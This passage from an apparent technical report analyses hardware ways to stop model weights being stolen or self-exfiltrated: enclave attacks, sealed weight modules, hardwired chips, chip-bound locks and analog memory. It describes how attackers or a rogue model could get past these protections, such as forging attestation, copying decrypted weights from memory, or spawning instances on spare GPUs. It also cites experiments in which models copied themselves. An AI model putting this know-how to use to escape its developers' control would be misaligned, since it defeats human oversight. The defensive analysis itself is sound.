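| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX attestation keys | Within a graduate student's budget | Physical access to the server |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected memory on Intel SGX, including attestation keys; also broke AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |
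| DDRop (2026) | Protected memory on Intel TDX, plus forged attestation; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the host's software |

These costs are very low for an attacker who wants a frontier model. The $159 figure for DDRop leaves out labour and development, but its designers have published the plans. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, argues that excluding physical attacks made sense when the necessary equipment cost a million dollars, but that excluding them no longer makes sense.

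Getting physical access to the server is harder than paying for the parts. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a technician or contractor at the data centre, someone who tampers with the hardware before delivery, or a government that compels access. Guards, locked racks and staff checks help against some of these attackers.

An attacker who can read an enclave's memory may get the weights directly. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like an enclave, so a key service that trusted the machine's report would send it the key that decrypts the weights. Keysight notes that each SGX platform has its own attestation key, but that someone checking a report can't tell whether a stolen key signed it.

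TEE.fail extended this problem to confidential GPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers used stolen attestation keys to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any enclave protection. Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so a break in Intel's or AMD's protection can undermine the GPU's too.

### How the chipmakers responded

Intel and AMD responded to all three 2025 attacks by saying that their products aren't meant to withstand attackers with physical access. Intel said it wouldn't give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. The response is consistent with what the companies had promised, but it gives a developer little reassurance, because the RAND study's recommendations for the most dangerous models include enclaves that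 resist physical attack.

Intel's practical advice includes using an optional mode on newer processors that checks the integrity of memory, which gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode also prevents DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. It doesn't stop attackers from forging attestation for their own machine, which is the more serious problem for a key service.

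Intel also suggested that owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control. A developer could then release keys only to chips it knows are in its own data centres, so a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless. An insider could still attack one of the developer's own machines.

Ordinary attestation is weak at confirming where a server is. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed that a client can check a genuine enclave and still send its data to a compromised machine. The protocol they studied establishes which software is running but not where the server is, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

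### Attacks that need only software

A model can't install a circuit board in a server without a person's help, so software attacks are a more direct concern for self-replication. Researchers disclosed several against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026. Fabricked, announced by ETH Zurich in April, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and let it forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *Mior* (2026) reported similar results in September using a related weakness. *SKYFALL* describes a flaw that lets privileged software extract data from protected virtual machines, and AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number.

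All three require privileged control of the host, which enclaves are supposed to withstand. A model confined to a narrow set of tools wouldn't have that control, but a model that administers servers might. AMD can't dismiss these attacks as physical. Vendors can often fix such flaws with an update, and a developer's key service can then refuse keys to machines whose attestation reports show that they lack the fix. Machines that received the key before the flaw became known would still have the key, and the developer would have to shut them down or update them separately.

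## Inference hardware that never releases its weights

A confidential GPU is a general-purpose processor with added protection. It could run a program that copies the weights as easily as one that answers questions, so the developer must ensure that only the right program gets the key. Engineers could avoid this problem by building hardware that runs a model but has no operation for reading out its weights. A secure weight module (SWM), so far only a proposal, would be a sealed device that a developer loads with weights once. A hardwired chip has the weights built into its circuits at the factory, and the Canadian company Taalas has made one.

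### How a secure weight module would work

Banks keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key to sign or decrypt data but never output the key itself. An SWM would protect weights in the same way, but it would be much harder to build. According to *AI Security Priorities*, existing hardware security modules contain relatively simple cryptographic chips, whereas an SWM would need what is effectively a full GPU inside the sealed case.

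The developer would first use attestation to check that the device was genuine and correctly configured, then write the weights into a store that accepts data only once. A separate area of memory would hold the user's input, the intermediate results and the output. Fixed pathways would connect the two areas, so the chip could calculate with the weights but not copy them into the second area. The chip would have only the instructions that inference needs. An independent monitor would continuously check that the chip was performing valid operations, and raise a fault if it wasn't. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, the device would erase its secrets.

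The main advantage of an SWM over an enclave is that it would have fewer parts for an attacker to exploit. Even the most advanced enclave systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, hypervisor, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would also better protect the weights from the model itself. In an enclave, a bug in the loader might let a model run commands where its own weights are stored, but an SWM would have no command that could copy them.

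A simpler device might also be easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that the design can't break a stated rule. This part of the case is less certain, because a chip that runs a frontier model at full speed won't be very simple. It would also need some firmware, since the proposal calls for secure updates. Under the proposal, the hardware must therefore enforce the rules about weights by itself, so that even compromised firmware couldn't release them.

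### How far off it is

*AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. These estimates may be optimistic if the firms hope to do the work. Engineers would also have to design the inference chip, the attestation and key-management systems, and an interface that prevents someone from gradually copying the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *AI Security Priorities* describes the complete module as probably several years from production.

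The performance target is a slowdown of less than 10%. Nobody has measured the slowdown because no device exists, and the design of the inference chip would probably slow it down more than the security features would. Engineers would also lose some of their usual debugging tools, since a detailed error report could leak weights. The proposed alternative is signed reports with carefully limited contents.

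Several people behind the proposal have a commercial interest in AI security. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded and own shares in Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. Their disclosure statement lists recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including those on audits, security standards and simulated attacks. The SWM isn't among the examples, although Irregular benefits from any general concern about stolen weights. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The conflict of interest seems a better reason to be cautious about claims that the problem is urgent than about claims that the device would work.

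### One device, one copy

An SWM would make instances much easier to count. Each device would hold one copy of the weights and couldn't make another, so there could never be more instances than loaded devices. A model too large for one device would need a complete set of devices for each instance. A rogue model in its developer's data centre couldn't start an extra instance on spare GPUs, because they would have no weights to load. It could at most try to get idle devices switched on.

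The model could be moved only by moving the device, not over a network. Moving an SWM to another building leaves no copy behind, which a network protocol can achieve only with trusted hardware at both ends. An export function would allow network transfers, but it would also bring back the migration risks that Keyfort and TDX were designed to manage, and the proposal requires that nobody be able to extract the weights.

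### Taalas's hardwired Llama

Chipmakers print each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a photomask. In mask read-only memory, this pattern determines the stored data, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), an open-source tool that converts certain AI models into chip designs, uses a simple version of this memory. Every weight in these models is −1, 0 or +1. Each weight gets one transistor, which the chip's wiring connects to a negative line, to neither line or to a positive line. To multiply an input by the weight, the chip only has to subtract the input, skip it or add it.

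Taalas's HC1 uses the same general approach for Llama 3.1 8B, which Qwen3.5-9B installed on various devices in Anthropic's tests. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication, but the company keeps the details secret. The chip also has rewritable memory for the current conversation and for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

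Taalas designed this hardware for speed. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic's announcement, gives a rate of 17,000 tokens a second for each user, enough to produce a 100-word answer in about 8 milliseconds. *AI inference cast in silicon*, an article from heise online, reports almost 16,000 in a test of the public chatbot. It gives about 230 for the same model on Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, based on Nvidia's own figures. No independent laboratory had published benchmarks by then, but the chatbot test suggests that Taalas's figure is roughly right.

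HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which was well over a year old when the chip appeared in February 2026. Bajic says that storing most weights in 3 bits and others in 6 made the chip's answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. Taalas calls the chip a "technology demonstrator".

Size is a bigger obstacle for frontier models. HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest area that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice-president of products, told The Next Platform that the next generation would hold 20 billion, and that even models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with 1 trillion would need 50 chips and one with 5 trillion would need 250. Those numbers are still practical for a data centre, but every chip would have a different pattern.

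Taalas planned to have a frontier model running on several chips by the end of 2026. In August, AMD agreed to buy the company, subject to regulatory approval, and it intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

### Reading weights from silicon

HC1's weights aren't secret, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B. A chip containing a private model would be a more attractive target. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates that hardwiring a model would raise the cost of extracting its weights from about $2,000 to more than $50,000, because a thief would have to physically examine the chip with specialised equipment.

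The $50,000 figure looks low beside Li's other estimates. He expects the work to take three to six months and puts the rent for a suitable laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Three months of continuous use would cost at least $450,000, although a thief might not need the laboratory every day. Stealing a large model spread over 50 chips would presumably cost more. But Li warns that measuring a chip's power use might be a cheaper way to get its weights, and that countermeasures would add 10% to 20% to the chip's area and power consumption. He based his analysis on simulations and small prototypes, and has not made such a chip.

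Li considers the barrier a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train. He recommends further protection for frontier models, which he assumes cost more than $50 million. His recommendation seems right, since even $450,000 is less than 1% of $50 million, and a government might pay far more.

An SWM's last defence is to erase its weights when it detects tampering, which a hardwired chip can't do because its weights are built into its wiring. A stolen hardwired chip would remain a working copy of the model indefinitely, unless its designers had added a separate lock.

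### The claim that hardwired chips nearly end self-exfiltration

A model trying to copy itself has far fewer options than a thief with a laboratory. In a forum post, *Model-weight self-exfiltration risks can be reduced to near-zero*, Jeremy Kalfus argues that a model would have almost no way to exfiltrate its own weights if developers ran deployed models only on hardwired chips that do nothing but carry out the model's calculations from input to output.

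A commenter objected to "near-zero", arguing that Kalfus could fairly claim to have closed off one threat, but that claiming to have almost eliminated the risk showed the wrong mindset for security. Kalfus replied that he couldn't think of another way for the weights to escape, since the numbers "don't exist anywhere digitally once the model is run". He added that he had no particular expertise in the field but that this didn't make him wrong.

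Kalfus is right about an important part of the problem. In Palisade's experiments, the open-weight models copied themselves by finding their weights file and sending it to another machine. A model on a hardwired chip would find no such file on the server around the chip, even if it had full control of that server. The protection doesn't depend on a key, an attestation report or an up-to-date hypervisor, so the software attacks on enclaves would not work against it.

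His reason is not quite accurate, though. HC1 is a digital chip, and Pai explains that its circuits turn each stored weight back into digital bits before multiplying, so the weights do exist in digital form inside the chip. Keeping them there depends on having no circuit that can send them out, including the circuits that a manufacturer might use to test finished chips. Outsiders can't check whether HC1 has such a circuit because Taalas hasn't published the full design.

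The commenter's objection applies more strongly outside the chip. Kalfus's proposal covers only deployed models, but a model exists as an ordinary file before anyone deploys it. Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into working hardware. Developers would want to test the model on GPUs before paying for chips, and many would want to use it internally during those two months. Early Anthropic policy treated escape during internal use as a separate danger, and hardwired chips wouldn't reduce it.

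### The master file

Sealed hardware protects only the copy inside it. Loading an SWM or designing a hardwired chip requires a master file of the weights, and anyone who gets that file can run the model on ordinary GPUs.

Making a hardwired chip can involve several digital copies of the weights, as Pai's tool shows. The tool starts with a checkpoint, the file of weights saved from training. It then writes each weight as a plus sign, a minus sign or a zero in a plain text file, which the chip-layout software uses to place connections. It also produces a circuit description containing the same weights, and another set of files for simulating the chip. All of these exist before a factory makes the chip. The tool computes a fingerprint for each file, which would reveal an alteration but not a theft.

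Pai wants anyone to be able to reproduce his chips, so he has no reason to hide these files. A company with a secret model could encrypt or delete most of them, but it would still have to send the finished pattern to the factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Taalas's chips. A developer that hardwired a private model there would give a company in another country something equivalent to its weights. Hardwiring would therefore remove copies of the weights from the data centres that run the model but add one in the supply chain.

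| Stage | Where the weights are with an SWM | Where the weights are with a hardwired chip |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Readable on the training computers | Readable on the training computers |
| Testing before release | On GPUs, or in the first loaded modules | On GPUs, because the chip doesn't exist yet |
| Making or loading the hardware | In a file that the developer sends to each module | In design files at the developer and a pattern at the factory |
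| Inference | Inside the module | In the chip's wiring, with any adapters in rewritable memory |
| Retraining | On the training computers again | On the training computers again |

Even so, sealed hardware would make the master file much easier to guard. A busy service on ordinary servers needs regular access to the weights, so it can't keep its key service offline for long. With sealed hardware, a company could start an instance by switching on a device that already holds the weights, assuming an SWM's write-once store keeps its contents without power. The company could then lock the master file in a vault and take it out only to load more modules or train a new version.

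If the weights were hardwired into a chip, the developer could, in principle, delete every digital copy once the factory had the photomasks, because the factory can print more chips without the original file. This would come closest to the situation Kalfus describes, in which the weights no longer exist as a file anywhere. The factory could still print unauthorised chips, but a model couldn't do that over the internet.

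### Updates and retraining

Few developers would delete the master file, because they need it to improve the model. Training changes the weights repeatedly, so it can't happen in a write-once store or in fixed wiring. The developer has to retrain the model on ordinary hardware and then load or manufacture new devices.

Each new version of a hardwired chip is expensive. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a 16-chip system for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They calculated that the simplest approach would need $6 billion of photomasks. Storing the weights in the upper layers of wiring would let all the chips share masks for 60 of their 70 layers, reducing the estimated cost of engineering and masks to $184 million. A new version with the same architecture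 would cost another $44.3 million. They based these figures on detailed chip layouts and have not built the system.

At those prices, an original version and two annual updates would cost about $273 million, excluding the cost of making the chips. Liu and colleagues estimate that with annual updates the system would still do 8.57 times as much work per dollar as a cluster of H100s, compared with 12.65 times if the model never changed. Updating every three months would cost $177 million a year. Li points out that Meta released Llama 3.1 only three months after Llama 3, and thinks hardwired chips suit models that change every one or two years.

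Taalas has a cheaper method that changes only two of the chip's metal layers for each new model. Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a reasonable number of chips made for it. If so, a developer that spent $1 billion on training could probably afford another $10 million for chips. The two-month delay might matter more, especially if the update fixes a dangerous flaw.

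HC1 supports adapters, which are a quicker way to change a hardwired model. But an adapter is an ordinary file, so someone who gains control of it might be able to change the model's behaviour without altering the chip. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, which suggests that small changes can do serious harm. A developer that chose hardwired chips for safety would need to control who can load an adapter.

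The SWM proposal calls for a way to update firmware and replace keys, but doesn't explain how a write-once store would receive a new version of the weights. If the store can be filled only once, every update to the weights needs new modules. Letting the owner erase and reload a module would make updates much cheaper, but the loading function would have to stay available throughout the device's life, and attackers could target it.

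Old hardware is a problem with either design. When a developer replaces an ordinary model, it can delete the old weights from its servers. A retired SWM or hardwired chip still contains a working model, so the developer has to track every device and make sure someone erases or destroys it.

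## Models made to work only on chosen hardware

A secure weight module or a hardwired chip would keep the weights from leaving the hardware. Hardware locks let the file leave but make it useless on unauthorised machines, so a developer could send a locked model over an ordinary network, or have it stolen, without giving away a working copy.

How much a hardware lock limits the number of instances depends on which chips it accepts. A type lock accepts every chip of a certain kind, so people can still run unlimited copies on those chips. A unit lock accepts only one individual chip, which comes closer to limiting the model to a single instance.

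### Locks that depend on number formats

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) built several types of lock, some of which exploit differences in which calculations chips can do efficiently. Of ten AI chips they compared, only two supported 4-bit integers. Some chips also speed up pruned models, in which many weights are zero, by skipping the zeros.

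The researchers call these locks "soft", because the model still runs on other hardware, only badly or slowly. To make one, they trained an existing model further to minimise

L(f<sub>a</sub>(x), y) + λ(ε − L(f<sub>u</sub>(x), y))²

L measures the model's error on input x, whose correct answer is y. f<sub>a</sub> is the model in its authorised format, and f<sub>u</sub> is the same model in an unauthorised format. The first term rewards accuracy in the authorised format. The second pushes the error in the unauthorised format towards a high target, ε, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The researchers set ε to 5. On the usual measure, guessing at random among ten categories gives an error of about 2.3, so a model with an error of 5 is confidently wrong.

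| Model and task | Unauthorised format | Original accuracy | Locked, authorised format | Locked, unauthorised format | Unlocked, unauthorised format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, images in 10 categories | Smallest 5% of weights set to zero | 93% | 92% | 11% | 93% |
| ResNet50, images in 100 categories | Smallest 5% of weights set to zero | 78% | 69% | 6% | 78% |
| ViT-B, images in 10 categories | Smallest 5% of weights set to zero | 99% | 99% | 10% | 99% |
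| BERT, positive or negative text | Smallest 5% of weights set to zero | 92% | 92% | 49% | 92% |
| ResNet50, images | 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating point | 88% | 91% | 30% | 89% |
| ResNet50, images | 8-bit floating point instead of 8-bit integers | 88% | 50% | 43% | 87% |

Pruning 5% of the weights did almost no harm to an unlocked model, so the lock caused nearly all the damage. The lock failed when both formats used 8 bits, because it badly damaged the model in both and left accuracy only 7 percentage points higher in the authorised format.

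These results don't show that the models would fail on most unauthorised chips. The researchers simulated the formats on a single type of GPU. In the successful tests, the authorised format was either the full model or a version more precise than the unauthorised one, and nearly all the chips in their comparison can run such formats. The lock therefore degrades the compressed versions of a model. This might hinder a model's spread to cheap devices like the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment, but a thief with data-centre GPUs could run the full version normally.

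A developer could instead authorise a format that few chips support, so that other chips would have to emulate it in software, which is slower. Clifford and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia A6000 GPU with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Emulating a pruned format cut the speed at which the model read prompts from 4,692 tokens a second to 2,468, and emulating 8-bit integers cut it from 3,505 to 1,865. An unauthorised user would therefore need about twice as many GPUs to match the original speed, which would be inconvenient but would hardly stop them. The pruned model in this test had 99.5% of its weights set to zero, far more than in any of the accuracy tests, so the speed and accuracy results for pruning don't apply to the same model.

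Retraining can also remove a soft lock if the attacker has suitable data. When the lock targeted models with half their weights pruned, image classifiers regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, compared with the 25 passes needed to install the lock. Locks that targeted 5% or 25% pruning held up better, and retraining didn't fully restore those models. The researchers found another attack that needs fewer resources and worked well against some locks, and they advise developers to choose the lock's settings carefully to avoid it.

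An April 2025 poster by Clifford and colleagues gives the same figures for accuracy and emulation, but overstates the compute needed for retraining. It puts this close to the compute needed for "initial training", which a reader could take to mean creating the model from scratch. The full paper compares retraining with fine-tuning a finished model for one task. Fine-tuning a model to install a lock took about one GPU-hour on average, so retraining models this small takes little compute.

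### Keys that a whole type of chip shares

Clifford and colleagues also tested "hard" locks, which encrypt the weights with a key derived from measurements of the hardware. A small image classifier scored 95.4% with the right key and 10%, the same as guessing, with a wrong one. Decryption took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds when the model loaded and didn't slow inference.

One of the paper's keys comes from the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of additions, and another from the rounding errors in a series of calculations. The paper's results show that GPUs of the same model produce the same rounding errors, although in one place it describes the errors as specific to individual devices. Clock counts are even less distinctive, since two different models, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave identical counts. Both measurements can also change with the software version, so a routine update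 might lock out a legitimate user.

The clock count contains at most 20 bits of information, which allows about a million keys. At the speeds the researchers measured, trying them all on the small classifier would take 4 to 33 days of processor time, depending on the encryption method. The slower methods make wrongly decrypted weights look like ordinary ones, so an attacker has to run the model to check each guess. Checking would take much longer with a large model.

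An attacker with an authorised chip wouldn't need to guess. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers who have physical access to authorised hardware, and they state that none of their locks provides security on its own. Their assumption is reasonable for a thief with the wrong equipment, but not for a model that copies itself within its developer's data centre. The next server there probably has the same GPUs, so a type lock would accept the copy.

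*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the developer more control by putting a secret key in each licensed accelerator. The method shuffles some of the most influential intermediate values in a language model or image generator, and a small circuit in the accelerator uses the key to put them back in order. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. But every accelerator that runs the same locked file needs the same key, so the lock doesn't limit how many can run it at once.

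Hiding such a key in the chip may not be enough. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers recovered key information from an early lock of this kind, HPNN, without reading the key from the hardware. It also points out that a lock that stops a copied model from running may still let an attacker recover usable weights or keep sending questions to an authorised device. LLA withstood the key-recovery attacks its designers tried.

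### Keys that come from one chip

Two chips of the same design are never exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small random differences between their transistors. A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a number that *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) calls a "silicon fingerprint". One common type uses SRAM, a fast kind of memory. Each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and many cells tend to settle at the same value every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip can regenerate its key from this pattern when needed, so there is no stored key for a thief to read.

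Temperature, voltage and ageing can change 1% to 5% of the pattern's bits between readings, according to *PDF* (2026), a paper on tracing models with PUFs. An encryption key has to be exact, so the chip has to correct these errors. Some bits are also predictable from others, which makes the key weaker than a random key of the same length. A 10-bit PUF might distinguish only about 256 chips instead of 1,024.

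To lock a model to one chip, the developer obtains the key that the chip's PUF produces from a particular input, called a challenge. The developer encrypts the weights with this key and sends them to the chip with the challenge. Another chip given the same file and challenge would produce a different key, so it could not decrypt the weights.

In *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar*, Singh, Zahoor and colleagues (2023) designed a single memory array that could both produce the key and run the model. They used resistive memory, in which each cell's electrical resistance represents data, and tested multiplication on a 16-by-16 array. In the last step of their design, the decrypted weights are written into the array. Resistive memory keeps its contents without power, so a thief who took the chip might be able to read the weights.

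Later designs keep the stored weights scrambled. *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data* (2025) presents RePACK, which stores the weights in a code that depends on a PUF on the same chip. RePACK's designers built the system on a real resistive-memory chip and calculated that an attacker would face 5.77 × 10<sup>75</sup> possibilities for a block of 128 columns.

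Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures*, showed how a chip can calculate with scrambled weights directly. Every weight in their network is +1 or −1. The PUF key determines a matrix D, which flips the signs of some rows of the weight matrix W, and a matrix P, which swaps some rows. The chip stores PDW instead of W and applies the same changes to each input x. The changes cancel out in the multiplication:

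(PDW)ᵀ(PDx) = WᵀDPᵀPDx = Wᵀx

The chip gets the correct result without restoring the original weights. A small network for recognising handwritten digits scored 96.74% without protection. After the researchers scrambled all three layers this way, it scored 10.51% when run without the key. The extra circuits increased power use by less than 1%.

Low accuracy without the key is weak evidence that a lock is secure. An earlier lock from the same group only swapped columns of weights, and in principle an attacker had to search 2<sup>768</sup> combinations. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) recovered about 85% of its key bits in roughly seven minutes without access to the PUF, which restored the model's accuracy to 93%, compared with 96% originally. They made the task somewhat easier by using one key for all three layers. They didn't test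 the newer combination of swaps and sign changes, but that method also rearranges the weights instead of encrypting them with an established cipher.

Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, made the random differences between chips part of the network itself. One layer is a pattern unique to the chip, and the other layers are trained to work with it. Weights copied from those layers should be of little use on a different chip. The drawback for a large model is that the developer would have to do some training separately for each chip.

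### Unit locks on existing chips

Most PUFs need special circuits. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 designs that instead use software to read a fingerprint from ordinary components. Software can normally read SRAM start-up patterns only when a device boots, which would suit a machine that decrypts its model once and then runs it for weeks. Some methods based on the timing of main memory respond in 3 to 90 milliseconds, but other memory-based methods take minutes. Nobody has demonstrated the processor-based designs on an unmodified commercial processor.

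Clifford and colleagues propose a third fingerprint, taken from SRAM. Judging by their results, it is the only one that could identify an individual GPU. It provides more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but they note in their poster that the necessary firmware support is missing.

Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system or firmware might be able to query the PUF repeatedly, or record its responses and replay them. A model with administrator access to its own server would have that control, so the developer would have to keep the PUF out of the model's reach as well.

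### What it would take to prove a lock secure

Locks of this kind usually come with evidence that certain attacks fail, which doesn't rule out other attacks. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, borrowed a stricter approach from cryptography. They define security as a game in which a developer transforms a model's weights and gives the result to an attacker. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. There are three versions of the game:

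- **Weight recovery:** the attacker wins by reconstructing the original weights almost exactly.
- **Efficient inference:** the attacker wins by producing the released model's answers with less computation than the released version needs.
- **Indistinguishability:** the attacker sees two different models trained on the same data and a transformed version of one of them, and has to determine which one it came from. If the attacker is right with probability p, the advantage is 2|p − ½|, which is zero for someone who guesses.

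Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of these guarantees, because an attacker may be able to use a model without recovering its exact weights. Yang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a scheme that provides either of the other two guarantees also prevents weight recovery.

They tested one published scheme, TaylorMLP, and it failed all three. TaylorMLP releases a language model in a form that gives the right answers but runs up to eight times more slowly. They recovered at least 99.76% of the protected weights in each of six models, and recovering those of the largest took less than ten minutes and cost $0.22. TaylorMLP isn't a hardware lock, so this result doesn't directly show whether the locks above are secure. The strongest candidate among those locks is standard encryption with a long PUF key. Its security would rest on a well-studied cipher, provided that nobody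 could obtain the key or the decrypted weights.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) prove in *OML* that no scheme can perfectly protect a model in users' hands against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries, because the attacker can work out what the model does from enough of its answers.

### Moving a model locked to one chip

With a unit lock, a model can run on no more machines than the developer has prepared copies for. If the developer has locked copies to 100 machines, a rogue model that sends one of those copies to a spare server can't run it there. Many models need several GPUs, so Clifford and colleagues suggest combining the fingerprints of all the GPUs. FlexHEG's encrypted export could provide either kind of lock.

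Moving the model is harder. Someone has to decrypt the weights, or take them from a master file, and encrypt them again for the new chip. The old chip's fingerprint stays the same, so any saved copy of the old file will still work there. A PUF keeps no record of where the model is supposed to be running. To prevent a second instance, the developer would need to disable the old chip or combine the lock with a migration protocol like Keyfort's. The developer would still need a well-guarded master file in case a chip failed.

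Most of these locks also protect the model only until it starts. Clifford and colleagues' hard locks put decrypted weights in memory as the model loads, and anyone who can read that memory can save an unlocked copy. In Palisade's experiments, the open-weight models copied their weights files, so a unit lock on those files would have blocked that route. Preventing copying from memory would require adding an enclave or using a chip that computes with scrambled weights.

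## Analog in-memory weights

Resistive-memory chips such as RePACK perform multiplication in the same array that stores the weights. In analog in-memory computing, the physical state of each memory cell represents a weight. That state is usually the cell's conductance, the inverse of resistance, which measures how easily current flows through it. No two arrays are exactly alike and no instrument reads conductance perfectly, which can make a model stored this way hard to copy. How hard depends mainly on which hardware the model was trained on.

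### How a memory array multiplies

The array is a grid with a memory cell wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. To run one layer of a network, the chip converts each input into a voltage and applies it to a row. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance multiplied by the voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents from all the cells in a column add together in the column wire. With two rows, the current in the first column is

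I<sub>1</sub> = G<sub>11</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>21</sub>V<sub>2</sub>

A digital processor would compute the same kind of sum by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. A converter at the end of the column turns the current back into a digital number.

Take a layer with two inputs, 2 and 1, and four weights. Let 0.1 volts stand for one unit of input and 5 microsiemens (µS, a measure of conductance) for one unit of weight.

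| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: input 2, so 0.2 V | Weight 2, so 10 µS; current 2 µA | Weight 4, so 20 µS; current 4 µA |
| Row 2: input 1, so 0.1 V | Weight 1, so 5 µS; current 0.5 µA | Weight 3, so 15 µS; current 1.5 µA |
| Total current | 2.5 µA | 5.5 µA |
| Output | 5 | 11 |

One unit of output is 0.5 microamps (µA), so the currents represent 5 and 11. These match ordinary arithmetic, where 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11. The array does all the multiplications and additions at once, and the weights never leave their cells.

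If the chip had set the 20 µS cell to 21 µS, the second column would carry 5.7 microamps and the output would be 11.4, an error of 3.6%. A real array has small errors like this in nearly every cell.

Conductance can't be negative, so chips commonly use two cells for each weight. IBM's *Inference and PCM statistical model*, part of the documentation for its analog simulation software, describes a scheme in which one cell holds positive values and the other negative ones. In the example above, the chip would store a weight of −3 as 15 µS in the negative cell and zero in the positive one, then subtract the negative cell's current from the positive cell's.

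The appeal of analog in-memory computing is that it can save energy. Moving weights between memory and processor can use more energy than the arithmetic itself, as Karfakis and Gupta (2026) explain in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. They cite projections that analog systems could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 GPU, for models small enough to fit. A large layer has to be spread across several arrays, and digital circuits add up the partial results. Digital circuits also handle calculations that don't use fixed weights, such as those that relate the words of a text to one another.

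### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton took the idea further in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), which proposes an alternative to backpropagation, the standard training method. He imagined a network that learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, whose connections and responses vary from device to device in ways nobody has measured. The learned values would be "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Hinton called such computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary weights are immortal in this sense because they work on any suitable machine.

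Hinton was concerned with energy and learning. He says in the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) that digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacturing so that the same model can run on different machines. Engineers who gave up that requirement could use very low-power analog hardware, as biology does. But one device could then pass on its knowledge only by having another mimic its outputs, a form of distillation that Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

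Digital models can share what they learn much faster, because thousands of identical copies can train on different data and average the changes to their weights. Backpropagation also scales better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. Hinton, the person most associated with uncopyable hardware, concluded that large digital systems, which can be copied, can probably learn much more effectively than brains.

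In an interview after he left Google in 2023, Hinton suggested that analog AI would be less dangerous because systems that can't exchange weights could not easily pool what they learn. This argument concerns shared learning more than a model copying itself. He doesn't repeat it in the abstract, where he calls it most urgent to ensure that digital superintelligences never want to take control. By August 2025 he was recommending that companies give their models "maternal instincts" towards people, according to Fortune (2025).

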